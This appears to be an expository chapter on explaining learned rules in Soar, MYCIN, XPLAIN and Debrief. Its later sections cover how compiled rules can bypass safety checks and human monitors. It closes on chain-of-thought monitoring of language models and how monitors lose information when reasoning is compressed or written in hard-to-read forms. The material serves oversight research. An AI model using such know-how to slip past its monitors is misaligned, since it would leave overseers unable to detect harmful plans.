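The Soar manual's page on *explain* describes a command for finding out how Soar learned a chunk. Soar's developers wrote the command because the newer method of chunking, despite its advantages, had made it much harder to understand where learned rules came from.

The gripper chunk, which compresses five rule firings into one rule, is the page's main example. An inspector can trace it as follows:

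1. Select the chunk. Soar prints its 14 conditions. Next to eight of them, it prints the route from the firing that tested the fact to the firing that produced the result.
2. Ask how the chunk was formed. Soar shows the last firing, which wrote the command to the output link, and lists all five firings by number and rule name.
3. Open any of the five. For each fact that the rule tested, Soar shows whether the fact came from a higher state or from the substate. If it came from the substate, Soar names the firing that created it, which the inspector can open next.
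4. Switch from variables to values. The general trace shows that two rules referred to the same block, and the trace of working memory shows that the block was B3.

Suppose the inspector wonders why the chunk requires the gripper to be empty. The trace shows that this condition came from the fourth firing, in which a rule proposed moving the gripper and tested that it held nothing. A programmer included that test, perhaps to stop the gripper from dropping a block, but Soar has no record of the programmer's reasons.

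The command also prints four warnings about a chunk: whether the reasoning tested for the absence of a local fact, whether Soar had to repair the conditions, whether it had to repair the actions, and whether a repair failed. All four are negative for the gripper chunk. That is mildly reassuring, but none of the warnings covers operator preferences that the chunk leaves out, so the delivery robot's chunk for crossing the bridge in any weather could trigger none of them. Another display, meant to show where the restrictions on a chunk's variables came from, does not work yet.

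Recording is off by default. A designer can turn it on for every chunk or for a particular one, but only before Soar learns the chunk, because Soar makes the record during learning. Without the record, the inspector has only the chunk and its name, which contains some clues. The gripper chunk's name includes the rule that produced the result, an abbreviation for the type of impasse and, apparently, the time of learning. The inspector could also run the agent again with recording on, but the agent will learn the same chunk only if it meets a similar situation and reasons in the same way.

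Soar's developers say they often record every chunk and justification while debugging, because the explainer is efficient enough. Computational overhead is therefore a weak reason to leave recording off during development.

### The reasons missing from MYCIN's rules

Even a complete record of rule firings can leave out the reasons that matter most. MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s, diagnosed infections and recommended antibiotics. When it asked a question, the doctor could type "WHY". In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient was a compromised host, someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor typed "WHY" three times. MYCIN replied that the answer would help determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed, which bore on whether the patient had received steroids, which bore on which organisms were causing the meningitis.

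These answers trace a path from one rule to the next. They don't explain why anyone should believe the rules. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, describes how this became a problem when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. His main example is the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The reasoning behind it has several steps:

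1. Tetracycline binds to growing bone.
2. This discolours the child's permanent teeth.
3. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change.
4. The doctor should therefore not prescribe the drug.

MYCIN could not report these steps behind the tetracycline rule because it had never gone through them. The people who wrote the rule did that reasoning, if anyone did. Soar could have recorded the reasoning behind the gripper chunk, since the agent did that reasoning itself.

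A rule's original derivation may never have existed. Researchers often called rules like MYCIN's "compiled knowledge", but Clancey found that physicians very often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct, and that they gave reasons slowly and tentatively when they gave any. He concluded that most of the rules were compiled only in the sense that they left out steps that rarely change from one patient to the next, and that experts had not deliberately composed them from reasoning steps. An expert may know only part of the causal theory behind such a rule, or may never have learned it.

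The missing steps matter when circumstances change. A doctor who understands the tetracycline rule knows that the drug will not kill a young patient but the infection might, and can decide to break the rule and accept discoloured teeth. MYCIN had no basis for that decision, because the rule mentioned only the patient's age. In another case, a type of meningitis from California's San Joaquin Valley appeared around San Francisco in patients who had not been to the valley, because unusual winds had carried the organisms there. Someone who knew that visiting the valley mattered because it exposed people to the organisms could see that the wind had exposed these patients too.

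MYCIN's rules also hid decisions about strategy. MYCIN established that a patient had meningitis before it asked whether the infection was bacterial, because a rule listed the conditions in that order. The rule's author presumably had a reason for the order, but MYCIN could not report it. The order in which MYCIN tried different rules was arbitrary, since it was just the order in which people had entered them. An inspector could not tell from the rules which order was deliberate and which was accidental.

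Adding reasons raises the problem of where to stop, since an explanation of the tetracycline rule could continue into the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone. Clancey dealt with this by connecting a rule to something the reader already understands. He wrote a program that related MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to a general account of infection, in which organisms enter the body, travel to a site, reproduce and cause symptoms. For example, it linked the rule about alcoholism to an explanation of how organisms from the mouth reach the lungs of a patient with weak defences.

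But a reason can satisfy people without being true. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists later discredited this explanation, but it still helps students remember a useful rule.

Clancey originally thought of the missing reasons as objective proof that a rule was correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he preferred to call them design rationales, which should record what was wrong with the previous version of a rule in use. People can always find reasons for or against a rule as circumstances change. On this view, a stored reason is evidence of what the designers were trying to fix, and someone still has to test whether the rule works.

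### Keeping the derivation while writing the program

In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) compared an ordinary expert system to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The cook can bake a good cake but can't justify the recipe. Swartout thought that a system could preserve the reasons behind a program by writing the program itself.

His test case was a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at slightly higher doses. The old version could describe how it handled high calcium, which was to set a reduction factor to 0.75 and add the condition to a list of reasons, but it could not explain what calcium had to do with digitalis. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows asked this kind of question, such as why the program called for a temporary reduction in the dose.

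XPLAIN started with a model of cause and effect in the heart and a set of general principles for treatment. It wrote the part of the program that anticipates poisoning in four steps:

1. It took the goal of anticipating a drug's toxic effects.
2. It found a principle for this goal: if a patient's condition adds to a danger that the drug also causes, reduce the dose.
3. It searched the causal model for such conditions. Low potassium and high calcium both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. Digitalis does the same, and the combination can lead to a fatal rhythm.
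4. It wrote a check for each condition and stored the match between the principle and the causal model.

XPLAIN compiles general knowledge into specific instructions, much as a partial evaluator does, but stores the derivation with the result. When a doctor asks why the finished program needs the patient's potassium level, it uses the stored match to explain the danger.

A stored derivation also helps an inspector check whether the reasons still hold. Swartout thought it would not be particularly difficult to add an index from each medical fact to the parts of the program that used it. If researchers discovered that high calcium did not add to the danger, an inspector could use the index to find the instruction that reduces the dose. Someone would still have to notice the discovery and correct the causal model.

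The best evidence for the approach is that it exposed a mistake in the old program, which treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as a condition that made patients more sensitive to digitalis. XPLAIN could not derive this instruction because the effect of myxedema did not add to the drug's effect in the way the principle required. Swartout checked the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the kidneys' removal of digitalis, so the drug builds up in the body. The condition therefore belonged in the program's model of excretion. The old instruction also reduced the dose, so a reader could easily have found it reasonable.

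The drawback of this approach is that someone has to write down the causal model and the principles before the system can derive anything. XPLAIN had reproduced only major portions of the digitalis program, and it could not explain some of its own requirements, including the one that had exposed the mistake. Swartout doubted that working backwards from a finished program would be easier, because it would take much the same knowledge and the same code might be consistent with several derivations.

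### Reconstructing the reasons afterwards

Debrief explains the decisions of TacAir-Soar's simulated fighter pilots by rerunning a past decision with parts of the situation removed, to test which parts affected the choice (Johnson, 1994, *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*). It can't read the agent's rules directly because Soar's designers prevented agents from doing so, to reflect how hard people find it to examine their own memory.

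Suppose the pilot has fired a missile, and after the mission someone asks why it started using its weapons. Debrief goes through these steps:

1. It recalls the situation at the time of the decision. During the mission, it recorded changes to selected facts whenever the pilot made a decision that a designer had marked as explainable.
2. It disconnects the pilot's reasoning from the flight simulator and runs it in the recalled situation, to confirm that the pilot would make the same decision.
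3. It removes one fact at a time and runs the reasoning again. If the pilot now decides differently, the fact mattered.
4. It reports the facts that mattered and any alternative decision it came across.

Debrief used seven of these altered runs to investigate the decision to use weapons. Two established that the other aircraft mattered, and five identified which facts about it mattered. Those facts included that the aircraft was known to be hostile, that the pilot had permission to engage it, and that the pilot had chosen an interception path. In slightly different circumstances, the pilot would have flown closer instead. The person can then ask why the pilot believed it had permission, and Debrief investigates that belief in a similar way.

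Debrief needs much less storage than a full trace. More than 6,000 rules fire in a typical mission, while Debrief stores the recalled situations in several hundred chunks. A designer has to tell it which facts to remember, but not how the pilot uses them. Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve found the explanations extremely helpful for judging the agent's behaviour and said the explanations increased their confidence in it. However, the pilots had no independent record of the agent's reasoning, so they could not check whether the explanations were accurate.

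How far such a reconstruction gives the real reason depends on what one means by a reason. Debrief runs the agent's own rules, so its answers are much better founded than a story that merely sounds plausible. If removing a fact changes the decision, the decision depends on that fact, at least in the reconstructed situation. But the method can miss some dependencies:

- The pilot may have acted because some fact was absent. Johnson warns that Debrief may not detect this unless the designer represents the absence explicitly, for example with the value "unknown".
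- Two facts may each have been enough. If radar and a wingman both identify an aircraft as hostile, removing either report changes nothing, so neither appears to matter.
- Debrief learns chunks from its own experiments and reuses them to explain similar decisions. If the pilot's rules have changed since then, these chunks may still give the old reasons.

Debrief also tests the agent as it is now, which may differ from the agent that learned the rule. Suppose it were used on the delivery robot, which prefers the bridge in all weather because its chunk omitted the condition about ice. Removing the fact that the bridge is free of ice would not change the decision, so the explanation would leave out ice. That would be correct for the current decision, even though the robot chose the bridge for its lack of ice when it learned the chunk. Repeating the experiment with the chunk suppressed would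 bring ice back into the explanation, and comparing the two explanations would reveal the condition that compilation had lost.

### Why skilled people explain their actions badly

People who have practised a skill are in a similar position to an agent with chunks. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can reliably report what passes through their short-term memory as they work. A beginner holds each intermediate result there long enough to mention it. With practice, people carry out the same steps without storing those results there, so they have much less to report.

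Anderson's geometry student fits this account. A listener could follow his reasoning while he was still reciting the postulate, but would have learned little beyond the answer once he no longer needed to recite it.

A skilled person who is asked for reasons afterwards may work out a plausible explanation from general knowledge. Clancey's physicians seem to have done this when they slowly produced justifications for rules they already followed. The explanation may be correct, but it is new reasoning about the action, not a memory of what led to it. A vague or mistaken report is therefore poor evidence that the person is hiding something or that the judgement was bad.

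The comparison also suggests two ways to learn more about a person's skill. An interviewer can record people while they are still learning, which corresponds to recording a chunk as Soar learns it. The interviewer can also give them an unfamiliar problem that forces them to deliberate, which corresponds to suppressing a chunk so that the agent has to reason again. But an unfamiliar problem may prompt different reasoning from the reasoning that produced the skill.

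### Checks that compilation bypasses

Compilation can hide an agent's reasoning from an inspector, and it can also remove safeguards. A check that runs during deliberation does not run when a compiled rule makes deliberation unnecessary. The check still protects people only if it became a condition of the rule.

Suppose a Soar agent recommends antibiotics and should never recommend tetracycline to a child under 8. It deliberates about an adult patient, whose age is in the superstate, recommends tetracycline and learns a chunk. Whether the chunk is safe for children depends on how the designer built the age check.

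| How the agent checks age during deliberation | What happens to the check in the chunk |
|---|---|
| The rule that recommends tetracycline requires the patient to be at least 8 | The chunk requires it too |
| One rule records an objection in the substate if the patient is under 8, and another recommends the drug if there is no objection | The chunk omits it |
| A rule prefers a different drug if the patient is under 8 | The chunk omits it |
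| A pharmacist watches the reasoning in the substate and can interrupt | The pharmacist has no reasoning to watch |

All four checks work while the agent deliberates, so tests run before it learns would show that it never recommends tetracycline to a child. After learning, three of the four designs would let it do so.

Soar's optional filter for absent local facts would reject the chunk in the second case. The option to include operator preferences would not help in the third, because the patient was an adult and the preference for another drug never arose. The designer would have to reverse the rule so that it prefers tetracycline for patients aged 8 or older. With the option on, Soar could then trace that preference and include the age in the chunk.

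Checks that rarely find a problem are especially likely to be left out of chunks. The agent learns mostly from ordinary cases, where these checks don't affect the result, so backtracing from the result doesn't reach them. A safeguard against a one-in-a-thousand emergency will probably not have been triggered on any of the occasions when the agent learned a relevant chunk.

A check that involves another person can survive compilation if the agent treats the person's answer as a fact about the current case. Suppose the pharmacist's approval arrives in the superstate, and the agent's reasoning tests that it is for this patient and this drug. The chunk will then include the same test, so it cannot fire for a new patient until the pharmacist has approved the drug for that patient. ACT-R also offers some protection, because production compilation cannot skip an interaction with the environment.

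### What it costs to restore the checks

The most direct remedy is to prevent learning in states where an important check takes place, using the settings described in Soar's *cmd chunk*. The agent then has to deliberate, and so run the check, each time it reaches one of those states.

The designer has to protect the higher levels as well, because Soar still builds a justification in the protected state. According to the Soar manual, that justification can later contribute to a chunk. If learning is still on in the state above, Soar may produce a chunk that skips both levels, including the one with the check. Turning learning off also doesn't affect chunks the agent already has.

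This remedy gives up some of the speed that compilation was meant to provide. Suppose a chunk takes 10 milliseconds to make a decision and deliberation takes 2 seconds. If 5% of decisions need protection, the average decision takes about 110 milliseconds instead of 10. That may be acceptable for a program that recommends drugs but not for one that flies an aircraft. The designer also has to know in advance which decisions need protection.

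Stored derivations leave the agent's speed almost unchanged, but they don't restore the check. They only help a person find the rules that omit it, which takes time. The simulated tank that Kennedy and De Jong studied learned 4,437 chunks, and an inspector who spent five minutes on each would need about 370 hours to review them all. An index like the one Swartout proposed could narrow the search to rules that depend on a particular fact, but it would miss rules that should depend on the fact and don't. To find those, the inspector would have to look up every rule that recommends tetracycline and see whether it lacks a condition about age.

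A third remedy is to suppress the rule in a random sample of cases, let the agent deliberate, and compare its answer with the rule's. The agent keeps most of its speed, and the inspector can find errors that nobody anticipated. If the agent deliberates in 1% of the cases above, the average decision takes about 20 milliseconds longer.

Rare errors can escape a sample for a long time. If a rule gives the wrong answer in a fraction *p* of cases, the probability that a sample of *n* cases contains at least one error is:

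1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The inspector needs about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of catching a rule that is wrong once in 100 cases, and about 3,000 for a rule that is wrong once in 1,000. If the agent checks only 1% of its decisions, it will use the second rule about 300,000 times, and make about 300 mistakes, before it collects 3,000 samples. An inspector who suspects a particular danger should therefore choose cases that involve it, such as children who need antibiotics, rather than rely on random ones.

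Sampling has other limits. The agent must deliberate without acting on the result, as Debrief does when it disconnects the pilot from the flight simulator. Suppressing one chunk may not be enough, because other chunks can replace parts of the original reasoning. And if the rule and the deliberation share a false premise, both will produce the same wrong answer.

The designer can also add a check outside the reasoning that examines every command before the agent carries it out. Such a check could block any recommendation of tetracycline for a child, whether it came from a chunk or from deliberation. The check works only for dangers that are evident from the command and the facts available to the checker, so it could not detect that the agent had chosen a permitted drug for a bad reason.

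### Monitoring the written reasoning of language models

Developers of language models face a related problem when they rely on a model's reasoning traces to detect bad behaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, argues that these traces offer a valuable but fragile opportunity for oversight. A person or another model can read a trace and notice a plan to do harm before the model acts on it. The argument is strongest for tasks so difficult that the model has to write out its steps to succeed. The paper does not claim that monitoring would catch everything, and it warns that changes in training or model design could make the traces less informative. It recommends that developers measure how well monitors can read a model's reasoning and consider the results when deciding how to train and deploy the model.

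Compilation is one way a monitor can lose information. Before Yu and colleagues trained a model to judge replies directly, a monitor could have noticed an irrelevant criterion in its written assessment. After training, the model gave only its verdict. The pharmacist who watches the Soar agent's substate loses the same kind of information once the agent has learned a chunk.

Such a model is harder to inspect than a chunk. A person can read a chunk's conditions, and Soar can record the firings behind it. Training changes the model's weights without producing a list of conditions, and the saved traces show only what the model wrote on the training examples, not which of those steps the new weights reproduce. A skill stored as text is easier to inspect because a person can read what it recommends, although not necessarily why the agent wrote it.

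Monitoring can fail for reasons other than compilation, so a drop in monitorability doesn't by itself show that a model has compiled its reasoning. Soar's record consists of the rule firings that produced the result, whereas a reasoning trace is text that the model generates, and even a long trace may omit or misdescribe what determined the answer. A model may also write less because the task is easy for it, or express its reasoning in a form that is hard for monitors to read. A developer who suspects compilation could compare versions of the model from before and after training on the same problems. Compilation becomes a more likely explanation if the later version gives the same answers with far fewer written steps and does not get worse when told to answer immediately.
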